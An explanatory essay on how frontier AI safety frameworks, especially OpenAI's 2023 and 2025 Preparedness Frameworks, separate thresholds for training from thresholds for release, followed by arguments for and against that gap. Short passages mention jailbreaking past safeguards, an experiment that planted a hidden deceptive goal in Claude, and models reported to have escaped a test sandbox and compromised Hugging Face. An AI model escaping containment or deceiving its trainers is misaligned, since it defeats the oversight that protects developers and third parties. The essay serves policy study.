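# Separate risk thresholds for developing and for deploying AI models

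## Training, internal use and release: the decisions a safety framework governs

A company that builds frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones, must decide whether to train each model, whether to let its own staff use it, whether to sell access to it and sometimes whether to give it away. A *safety framework* is the company's published policy for making these decisions. It lists abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company must have in place before it goes further with a model that has them.

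Some frameworks set two risk thresholds. If a model exceeds the lower one, the *release threshold*, the company may keep training and studying it but may not release it without specified safeguards. If a model exceeds the higher one, the *development threshold*, the company must stop training it, or may continue only with specified safeguards.

### A model's life, stage by stage

A language model consists mostly of its *weights*, a very large collection of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. So it matters at every stage who has access to the model and which systems it can use.

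Training starts with *pretraining*, in which developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. At this stage, the engineers who run the job have access to the model. The firm that owns the data centre may too, since some developers rent their computing power. The model itself can reach almost nothing, because it is only predicting the next piece of its training data and nobody has connected it to any tools.

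That changes in *post-training*, when developers turn this raw model into something useful. They train it to imitate chosen examples, and they also use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever produced the high-scoring attempts. The score may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a computer program passes its tests. A model may write and run code to learn programming, or use a browser or a file system to learn longer tasks. Developers usually confine this activity to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, so what the model can reach depends on how well they built the sandbox. A model in reinforcement learning is therefore already acting, many thousands of times, before anyone has decided to use it for anything.

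Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them. Most testers work for the company, though outside groups sometimes get access. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a list of practices that companies might adopt, recommends giving outside evaluators versions of a model without its safety restrictions and letting them train it further. It also recommends that they work through an interface from which they cannot download the weights, unless security is good enough. The few people with access to a model under test may therefore be using a version with fewer restrictions than any released to customers.

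The next stage is *internal deployment*, which Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines as making a model available only within the company that developed it. Employees across the company can then use the model for practical work. The model may have access to the company's code, its computing clusters and the software that trains its successors, possibly with fewer safeguards than the version customers use. Outsiders see very little of this, and Bengio and colleagues identify internally deployed systems as a particular gap in what the public and policymakers know.

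A *limited release* opens the model to selected partners or vetted customers, and a *general release* opens it to the public, usually through an app or an API (an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model). The model can then reach whatever its users connect it to, such as mailboxes, websites and company databases. The developer still holds the weights, so it can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model.

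Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, run it on private hardware and train it to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall it. The UK government therefore classes publishing weights as irreversible deployment. It also treats giving a model tools or internet access as a separate stage that may need its own safeguards, and it advises companies to try small or reversible deployments before large or irreversible ones.

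These stages overlap. Developers keep fine-tuning a model after release, using what they learn from its users, so a company has to revisit permission to train even after it has approved a release, and the same model may need both permissions at once.

### If capability X, then safeguard Y

Most frameworks are based on a conditional rule, which the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) states in general form. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development if it needs time to arrange them.

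The essay works through a case about chemical and biological weapons. Imagine a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep expertise. The capability that triggers the rule, which the essay calls a *tripwire*, is the ability to advise this person interactively until they have a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. If a model can do that, the developer takes on two duties:

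1. It may deploy the model only in ways that make a determined person reliably fail to get such advice.
2. It may store the model only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

According to the essay, a developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even store it. In practice, this probably means pausing development once there are warning signs that the tripwire is near.

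The first duty applies once somebody can use the model, and the second applies as soon as the weights exist, even if the company never plans to release them. A single dangerous ability can therefore require a company to meet one condition to have a model and another to offer it to people.

Evaluators can't run the experiment that would settle the question, which is to have novices build and release a weapon with a model's help, so they set easier tasks, such as expert-level biology questions or laboratory work with a harmless organism. A model that does badly on these is probably some way from the capability threshold. A cautious company also leaves a buffer by requiring safeguards once tests show a model approaching the threshold.

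Part of the appeal of such rules is political. People who expect dangerous models soon and people who think they will never arrive can support the same rule, because the sceptics expect it to require little beyond the tests. The rule also helps a company plan. If the company thinks its models will reach the tripwire in two years, its security team knows it has two years to prepare.

The rule has weaknesses, several of which the Carnegie Endowment essay concedes. Tests can probably never show that a model lacks the capability, since better prompting or further training may bring it out later. The rule is much better suited to sudden catastrophes that a company could prevent than to harms that accumulate from many small incidents. Voluntary promises are also unlikely to restrain companies competing for a large market.

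The wording of the frameworks is another problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve companies' documents, found commitments so vague that outsiders could hardly predict what a company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. An "if X, then Y" commitment constrains a company only to the extent that others can check both X and Y. A company that adopted every leading practice already used by its peers would score only 54% in the assessment, which is three times the current median.

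### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The rule refers to what a model can do, although people ultimately care about harm. Suppose a model can coach a novice through making a known biological weapon. A *capability threshold* might require special safeguards for any model with that ability. A *risk threshold* would instead limit the likely harm, by forbidding the company to raise the chance of a successful attack by more than, for instance, one in ten thousand.

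This model would cross the capability threshold both on a well-guarded server available to thirty researchers and in a free public app, because its abilities are the same in both places. It might cross the risk threshold only in the app.

Other industries routinely use risk thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a single plant as unacceptable above one in ten thousand and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

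AI developers cannot yet estimate risk reliably enough to support a strict risk threshold. The risk from a model depends on its abilities, how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. A company can test the model's abilities but mostly has to guess at the other factors. A strict threshold would also reward a company for underestimating the risk.

The amount of computation used to train a model is easier to measure than its capabilities or risk, but Koessler and colleagues consider it such a poor proxy for risk that it should serve only as a first filter for models that deserve scrutiny. Capability is more closely related to harm than computation is, and easier to evaluate than risk. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Companies do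 largely rely on capability thresholds, which are the most common approach in published frameworks, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

If companies could measure risk well, a single limit might do for both training and release, since the same model could fall below it on a guarded server and above it in a public app. Companies use capability as a substitute for risk, but measures of capability leave out who can reach the model and under what protections. A framework built on capability therefore has to account for access and protections separately.

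### Where the frameworks came from

In September 2023 the evaluation group ARC Evals, now called METR, set out the idea of a responsible scaling policy. "Scaling" is the industry's word for making models more capable. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), such a policy specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue deploying models or making them more capable.

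The proposal already set separate conditions for building and deploying a model. For a model that could increase the risk from biological weapons, METR wanted strong information security in place before it was built, and monitoring and usage restrictions before it was deployed. The proposal counted internal use as deployment, so a developer that could not stop users, including its own staff, from getting help with such weapons would have to withhold the model from its employees too.

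Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in the same month, according to METR's *Published company policies*. In October the UK government listed "responsible capability scaling" first among its nine recommended processes, and warned that merely possessing some models may be dangerous because a company might fail to secure the weights. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024.

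The idea became an international pledge in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. Four more joined later. Each signatory promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to publish them before the next summit, in Paris in early 2025. The companies also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep its risks below those thresholds, according to the text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reported that 27 countries agreed at the same summit to work on shared risk thresholds for both development and deployment.

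The pledge is voluntary, each company chooses its own thresholds, and the prohibition applies only after safeguards have failed. The words "develop or deploy" also don't require a separate limit on training, so a company could satisfy them with a single set of thresholds for both decisions.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies that twelve companies had published by December 2025. Nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight contained conditions for halting development. Six had both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Naver, Amazon and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment, while Magic and NVIDIA had them only for halting development. These counts may have changed, because Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and California now requires large developers to publish a framework.

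### Two permissions

Frameworks can separate the two decisions in more than one way. METR's example from 2023 attaches different safeguards to building and to deploying a model with a single dangerous capability, so conditions on training apply as soon as the model has that capability. OpenAI's original framework used two risk levels. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* summarises the rule: after safeguards, a model rated "medium" or below could be deployed, and one rated "high" or below could be developed further. The limit on training was therefore one level higher than the limit on release.

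The obvious reason to set different limits on training and release is that far fewer people can reach an unreleased model, and its developer can still change it or delete it. The strength of that reason depends on how much harm a model can do before release, which METR, for one, thinks the industry has underrated. Many companies and outside testers concentrate on checking models just before public release, much as manufacturers crash-test cars. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that this works for products whose main danger is to the customer. An unreleased model, however, may already be running code and doing its developer's work, and its weights are already worth stealing.

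## The two cut-offs in OpenAI's framework, 2023 and 2025

OpenAI has separated training from release most clearly, because it once set a maximum risk score for each decision. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) allowed release of models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and further development of those that scored "high" or below after safeguards. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped those scores and attached requirements directly to two levels of capability.

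Critics disagree about whether OpenAI loosened its rule or only reworded it. The 2023 and 2025 versions give much the same result for a model that could help people make biological weapons. The 2025 version is looser for a very persuasive model or one that speeds up AI research, but stricter on paper at the very top of the scale.

### Four levels and a scorecard

The 2023 framework had four categories of danger: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN); persuasion; and model autonomy, which covered a model's ability to act, copy itself and do AI research without human direction. Each category had four levels, rising from "low", which meant the danger was not yet a significant problem, to "medium", "high" and "critical". OpenAI called its boundaries between the levels speculative and expected to revise them.

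OpenAI planned to give each model two grades per category and record them on a *scorecard*. The *pre-mitigation* grade describes the model without safeguards. Testers would test the raw model with prompts tailored to the task, along with versions that OpenAI had trained further for a particular misuse. For the *post-mitigation* grade, they would run the same tests on the model with its safeguards in place. OpenAI's sample scorecard includes an imaginary model that persuades people about as well as a newspaper opinion piece. With safeguards, the model is about as persuasive as a low-quality article, so its persuasion grade falls from medium to low.

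OpenAI used the post-mitigation grades to decide whether it could release a model or develop it further, and the pre-mitigation grades to decide how well it had to protect the model from theft. If a model reached high or critical in any category before safeguards, OpenAI had to harden the security around it, for example by limiting access to a short list of named people. It makes sense to base this requirement on the model without safeguards, since someone who stole it might not keep them in place.

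OpenAI applied the rule to forecasts as well as test results. In one of its example scenarios, staff discover a better prompting technique and project that a model will reach critical in cybersecurity within six months, when its training finishes. OpenAI would then stop training the model until it had safeguards that could hold the post-mitigation grade at high. The rule exempted work that makes a model safer. For any model that was critical before safeguards, OpenAI also needed dependable evidence that the model would not start critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to.

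OpenAI defined deployment as releasing a technology "for external impact", and development as activities that enhance the technology. An employee who uses a finished model for everyday work is doing neither. Unlike METR's proposal three months earlier, the two cut-offs therefore left internal deployment largely uncovered.

### Six models under the 2023 rule

The six models below are invented. Each cell gives the grade before safeguards, then the grade after them.

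| Model | Cybersecurity | CBRN | Persuasion | Autonomy | Release? | Further training? | Hardened security? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | medium → low | low → low | medium → medium | low → low | yes | yes | not required |
| B | medium → low | high → medium | medium → low | medium → low | yes | yes | required |
| C | medium → low | medium → low | high → high | medium → low | no | yes | required |
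| D | medium → low | medium → low | medium → low | high → high | no | yes | required |
| E | critical → medium | medium → low | low → low | medium → low | yes | yes, with evidence of alignment | required |
| F | critical → critical | medium → low | low → low | medium → low | no | safety work only | required |

OpenAI judges a model by its highest risk grade in any category. Model C is low in three of the four categories after safeguards, but its high grade in persuasion prevents its release. OpenAI chose this approach because abilities in different fields don't necessarily improve at the same rate. A company that waited for every grade to rise, or averaged them, could miss a model that was dangerous in only one way.

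Models C and D fall between the two cut-offs, so OpenAI could keep training them but could not sell them. Models E and F have the same hacking ability before safeguards. OpenAI could release Model E because its safeguards lower its risk grade by two levels, but it would have to stop training Model F because that model's safeguards do not lower its grade.

How OpenAI measures the effect of safeguards therefore matters a great deal, and its method could not detect all of them. The framework counted restricted access as a safeguard, and noted that releasing a model only to trusted parties might be enough to lower its risk. But repeating the same test on a model can show only that it now refuses dangerous requests, not that access is limited to a few vetted people.

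*OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, an early response posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed the basic idea of setting in advance how deployment and development would depend on test results. It also expressed hope that OpenAI would lower the thresholds in the final version.

### The 2025 rule

In February 2025 OpenAI still described both cut-offs as current policy. It replaced them two months later.

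The 2025 framework's two levels, High and Critical, describe only what a model can do. High capability significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, while Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. OpenAI decides separately whether its safeguards are good enough, and no longer gives models a post-mitigation grade.

For a model with High capability, OpenAI must have security controls during development, and before release it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a model with Critical capability, it needs such safeguards during development too, even if it never plans to release the model.

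OpenAI also cut the list of categories to three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of subjects for further research, along with the parts of the old autonomy category on long unsupervised tasks and self-copying. It removed persuasion from the framework entirely.

The next table applies this rule to the same six models. It assumes that a model graded high or critical before safeguards under the 2023 framework would have High or Critical capability in the matching 2025 category, although OpenAI reworded several of the definitions.

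| Model | Capability under the 2025 framework | Before release | During further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | below High | no special requirement | no special requirement |
| B | High, biological and chemical | sufficient safeguards against misuse | High-standard security controls |
| C | below High, since persuasion no longer counts | no special requirement | no special requirement |
| D | High, AI self-improvement | sufficient safeguards under the general rule, but only security controls in the specific guidelines | High-standard security controls |
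| E and F | Critical, cybersecurity | sufficient safeguards | a halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, then safeguards that meet it |

Model B gets roughly the same treatment as before. Model C, which OpenAI could not have released in 2023, now faces no requirement under the framework.

The result for Model D is unclear because OpenAI's general rule requires safeguards before it releases any model with High capability, while its guidelines for self-improvement list only security controls at that level. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, concludes from the guidelines that OpenAI would be content to offer such a model to everyone through an API, as long as the weights were secure. OpenAI treats High in this category mainly as an early warning that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, which would explain why it requires so little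 at that level. The 2023 rule was stricter because it barred the release of a model with a high autonomy grade until safeguards lowered the grade to medium.

The 2025 framework also covers some of the internal use that the earlier one missed. OpenAI requires safeguards against *misalignment* (the model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) before large-scale internal deployment of a model with High capability in cybersecurity. The AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), considers this much better than the old version's single sentence on alignment, but objects that only the cybersecurity category clearly triggers the requirement. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

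### Whether the release rule became looser

Much of the press coverage treated the change as a retreat. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, having previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". This compares two different measurements, because the old limit applied to a model after safeguards and the new High level describes a model without them. OpenAI could already release a model with high raw capability in 2023, as Model B shows. In one of the 2023 framework's worked scenarios, safeguards bring a highly persuasive model down to medium, and OpenAI can then approve its release.

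Mowshowitz calls the new rule "a rather large retreat on the commitments" but concludes that it is not a functional change, since in both versions OpenAI deals with High risk by adding safeguards. He had hoped for more from the first version. It did not explain how OpenAI would lower a grade, so a reader could think the company would have to remove the dangerous ability itself. OpenAI rules out that reading in the 2025 version, where it writes that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability.

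The 2023 and 2025 cut-offs differ in how much risk may remain after safeguards. In 2023 the safeguarded model had to fit the published definition of medium. For CBRN threats, this meant it could give meaningful extra help to experts, but not to people with only basic training. In 2025 the safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI doesn't say how much may remain. Stein-Perlman calls this standard "super vague" and points out that sufficiently minimizing the risk would be the right condition for a model of any capability. An outsider could at least have argued that a model did not fit the definition of medium, but it is much harder to show that OpenAI has not sufficiently minimized a risk.

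However, the old standard relied on tests that had a serious flaw. Stein-Perlman explains that safeguards usually work when a tester simply asks a dangerous question, but users can get around them by *jailbreaking* the model, which means tricking it into answering anyway. A model could therefore score medium with its safeguards on and still give a patient attacker help that would score high. OpenAI had intended to test safeguarded models under the worst conditions it knew of, so a thorough tester might have caught this. Still, OpenAI now calls re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed".

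Under the new method, OpenAI lists the plausible ways a model could cause severe harm, matches each with safeguards, and tests those safeguards directly. For instance, it might offer the public rewards for finding jailbreaks. This should produce better evidence about whether the safeguards work, but OpenAI then compares that evidence with a vaguer standard.

OpenAI's tests of raw capability may have become weaker. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test versions of a model that it had trained further for misuse. The 2025 framework mentions such training only as an example of what testers might do if OpenAI plans to release the weights. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Goldman and Kahn, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" on this point, though he was glad overall that it had updated the framework. If weaker testing leads OpenAI to rate a model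 below High, neither the release rule nor the development rule applies to it, so this change could matter more than the wording of either rule.

Removing persuasion loosened the rule. OpenAI says persuasion doesn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company now handles persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn found this reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release.

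Mowshowitz objects that these measures suit ordinary propaganda but not the old critical level, at which a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. People under that kind of influence might not want to undo it. His objection is strong for critical persuasion, and he thinks the problem begins well below that level. But the 2023 rule already blocked release at the high level, which OpenAI compared to the influence of someone who can change a whole country. OpenAI's explanation does not make clear why harm on that scale could never be severe.

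### The removal of low and medium

OpenAI says it dropped the two lower levels because they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the change, presents the two remaining levels as thresholds, each with specific commitments.

Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could release a model graded low or medium, and the rule treated the two grades alike. New requirements applied only when a model moved from medium to high, and the 2025 framework keeps that boundary as its High threshold. Mowshowitz concedes most of this. He accepts that every model is at least low, that everyone had accepted the release of medium models, and that by 2025 any decent model would be medium anyway.

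Still, he regrets the loss, because the four levels let people discuss how close a model was to danger. He had used them to give GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, estimated scores such as 2.1 for cybersecurity and 1.5 for persuasion, on a scale from 1 (low) to 4 (critical). OpenAI has promised to keep publishing capability evaluations for major releases, but readers no longer get a grade that separates a harmless model from one just below High.

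In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) classify each provision of the framework by how firmly it pushes the company towards an action. They conclude that removing the lower levels "encourages" OpenAI to deploy models with medium capability for severe harm. Their example is o1, which OpenAI released after rating it medium for biological and chemical threats and for persuasion.

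But OpenAI released o1 under the old framework, which expressly allowed it, so removing the word "medium" gave the company no new permission. The example better supports the argument that the release threshold had always been too high, and Coggins and colleagues do recommend a lower one. They also stress that OpenAI's chief executive can overrule the internal group that recommends safeguards, which was already true in 2023.

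### The order to halt development

Under the guidelines for Critical capability, which use nearly identical wording for all three categories, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". The company had not written such a standard when it published the framework in April 2025. It said that it had no models with Critical capability and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

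On paper, this is stricter than the 2023 rule. Under that rule, OpenAI could keep training a model with critical raw capability as long as safeguards held its grade at high, and could release it, like Model E, if safeguards brought the grade down to medium. Under the 2025 text, training must stop no matter how well the existing safeguards work, because there is no standard for them to meet. The new instruction also lacks the old exception for work that makes a model safer, so read literally, it would stop that work too.

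OpenAI decides how long a halt lasts, since it writes the standard and needs nobody else's approval for it. The instruction itself requires OpenAI only to *specify* adequate safeguards, but the general rule requires Critical models to have sufficient safeguards working during development. Together, the two provisions require OpenAI to stop, write the standard and meet it before continuing. Stein-Perlman observed at the time that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities, so the instruction was a placeholder for a rule the company still had to write.

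A limit on development also depends on testing the model during training. In 2023 OpenAI promised tests before, during and after training, including whenever *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had more than doubled. The 2025 framework still provides for tests during development but drops this schedule. Instead, if OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, the company chooses a suitable point in training to test it. If the forecast is wrong, OpenAI may learn only after training that it should have stopped.

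The framework was still in this form when OpenAI first needed the Critical level. In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated a model called Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, according to its *Path to Astra*.

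## Reasons to allow training above the release threshold, and objections to them

A framework with two thresholds allows a company to train and study a model that it considers too dangerous to release. Defenders of this arrangement make four main arguments. An argument supports setting the development threshold higher than the release threshold if it shows that a company can safely train a more capable model than it can safely release. If it shows only that a model needs different safeguards inside the company than outside it, a single capability threshold would be enough, with separate lists of safeguards for training and release.

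### Fewer people can reach an unreleased model

The simplest argument concerns misuse:

1. To misuse a model, a person has to send it requests or obtain its weights.
2. Before release, only staff and a few testers can send requests, and the company guards the weights.
3. The same model therefore carries less risk of misuse before release than after it.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for governing the most capable models, recommends that developers not deploy a model that poses severe risks they cannot confidently reduce. Anthropic took this course in April 2026, when it refused to release Mythos Preview publicly until there were safeguards for its most dangerous abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The model could find tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Elon Musk similarly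 said in September that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

This argument can be strong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one person in a million would try to use a model for a serious attack, and a public release brings in ten million users. The company should expect ten attempts. If one attempt in a hundred gets past its safeguards, it should expect 0.1 successful attacks. Now suppose the company restricts the model to 300 employees but gives them a version that never refuses, so that half of all attempts succeed. It should then expect 300 ÷ 1,000,000 × 0.5, or 0.00015, successful attacks. That is more than 600 times lower, although the internal version is much easier to misuse.

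The calculation leaves out theft and anything the model does that nobody asked for. It also assumes that attackers can't get an equally good model elsewhere. When OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that this helped, because other people could easily replicate the work, but thought it might still set a useful precedent, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Withholding a model therefore delays attackers by roughly that long. Defenders can use those months to repair software, but the company can't permanently prevent others from developing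 the same ability.

Restricting access also does little to prevent harm caused by the model itself, and staff may be using a riskier version of it. Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that companies often internally use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped their sandbox during testing and compromised parts of Hugging Face, an AI platform, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

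The argument from limited access applies to abilities that are dangerous because many people might use them, such as giving advice on weapons. On its own, it justifies only different safeguards before and after release at the same level of capability. It justifies a higher threshold for development if developers can still secure the model at a capability level where no filter on a public app would be good enough. Having few users does not justify a more lenient threshold for a model that might act dangerously by itself.

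### A model's abilities are unknown before training

A company can obey an absolute ban on training models above some risk level only if it can predict which training runs would produce one. But developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports. So it seems a framework has to tolerate some models above the release threshold, because companies will sometimes make them by accident.

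The best evidence for this unpredictability comes from someone who wants limits on training anyway. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes how OpenAI measures progress in pretraining. Researchers give the model text or code that it did not see in training and check how well it predicts each *token*, a word or piece of a word. For N tokens, the *log-perplexity* is

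$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}),$$

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score means better predictions. The table gives Pachocki's scores. The third column converts them into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What appeared at that level |
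|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | below 0.8 | above 45% | transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model given open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | unknown |

A rise in score from 40% to 47% looks too small to separate a useful chatbot from one that produces new mathematics. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and does not know what will appear in the next range of scores.

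Pachocki nevertheless concludes that developers should agree not to go beyond a certain score until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example by inventing a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. A company could apply this development threshold without knowing what the model can do, because it can measure the score during pretraining.

Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without improving its perplexity. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all the progress in between came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, so a limit on perplexity would have missed it. Companies also use different data and divide text into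 tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Pachocki has not proposed a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS.

Tests during training can cover part of this blind spot. OpenAI's schedule, since abandoned, was to test whenever effective compute more than doubled. On that schedule, the company could have expected to notice a dangerous ability within about one doubling after it appeared, provided the tests could detect it. More frequent tests would reveal such abilities sooner.

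The argument from unpredictability therefore excuses a company for crossing the threshold unknowingly, but gives it no reason to continue training once it finds out. If anything, uncertainty about where a dangerous ability will appear is a reason to stop earlier and leave a buffer. The argument does support a rule that a company should stop the run, protect the weights and assess what the model can do when it discovers that the model is above the threshold.

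### Safety research on dangerous models

Anthropic has long argued that it must build advanced models to learn how to make them safe. Methods that work on a weak model may fail on a strong one, so researchers need to test them on the strong one. Someone therefore has to train a dangerous model before anyone can release a safe one with the same abilities.

Vox's 2023 article *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes an experiment of this kind. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger was planning a version of the company's model Claude with a public goal, such as giving helpful answers, and a secret one, such as using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to know whether standard training with human feedback would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested that it might, because naive deception is inefficient. Hubinger replied that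 a good result would be hard to interpret, because the researchers might not have tried hard enough to make the model deceptive. Training could remove clumsy deception without removing a more sophisticated kind.

That is a good reason to want a capable model. But the experiment needed only an ordinary version of Claude with a fault the researchers had planted, and the secret goal was harmless. So researchers can learn something about deception from a model that could not do much damage by deceiving them.

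In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because studying the alignment of that year's models was like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, companies can do years of safety research on the models they already have, and the need for something to study is a much weaker reason to train a new one than it was in 2023. He concludes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, although he insists that pacing does not mean halting training.

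A defender can reply that results from today's models will go out of date. Pachocki expects current methods of auditing alignment to work less well as models improve, partly because models will become more aware that they are being tested. Researchers would then need the new model to find out which methods still work, but they would also be less able to tell whether it was safe to work with. That favours small steps, with a long study after each one, over a wide gap between the two thresholds.

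Anthropic's recent experience suggests that a company can make progress on safety by delaying training, through work that doesn't require its next model. In November 2026 it announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the delay helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

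The same argument applies to society's defences. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help people repair them before attackers have a comparable model. But most of that software belongs to other organisations, so they need access too, and giving them access is already a limited release. To help them, the company needs an exception to its release threshold for vetted defenders, whatever its development threshold.

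Safety research justifies keeping a dangerous model in a well-guarded setting where a small team can study it. OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed this by exempting work that made a model safer, without raising the threshold for other work. Safety research is a weak argument for letting hundreds of employees use the model to write code.

### Falling behind less careful rivals

The argument from competition runs as follows:

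1. Several companies and countries can build powerful AI, and some are less careful than others.
2. If a careful company stops training, the rest will carry on.
3. The company in front has the most influence over how the others behave.
4. A careful company therefore lowers the overall risk by continuing to train, even if it does not release the result.

Most of this reasoning comes from Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also thinks a leading company improves its rivals. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and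 thinks it works best for the company in the lead. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

There is some evidence that a rival will fill a gap left by another developer. After a dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude, and OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). But OpenAI already had models to sell and could not have trained a better one in that time, so the case doesn't show that a rival will train a more capable model when another developer holds back.

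Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic makes other companies hurry towards superintelligence by trying to stay in front, even as its responsible behavior makes them somewhat more responsible. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate", so the gain in responsibility doesn't make up for the added haste. Amodei also concedes that a company can influence its rivals from second place, though less strongly, so leading may matter less.

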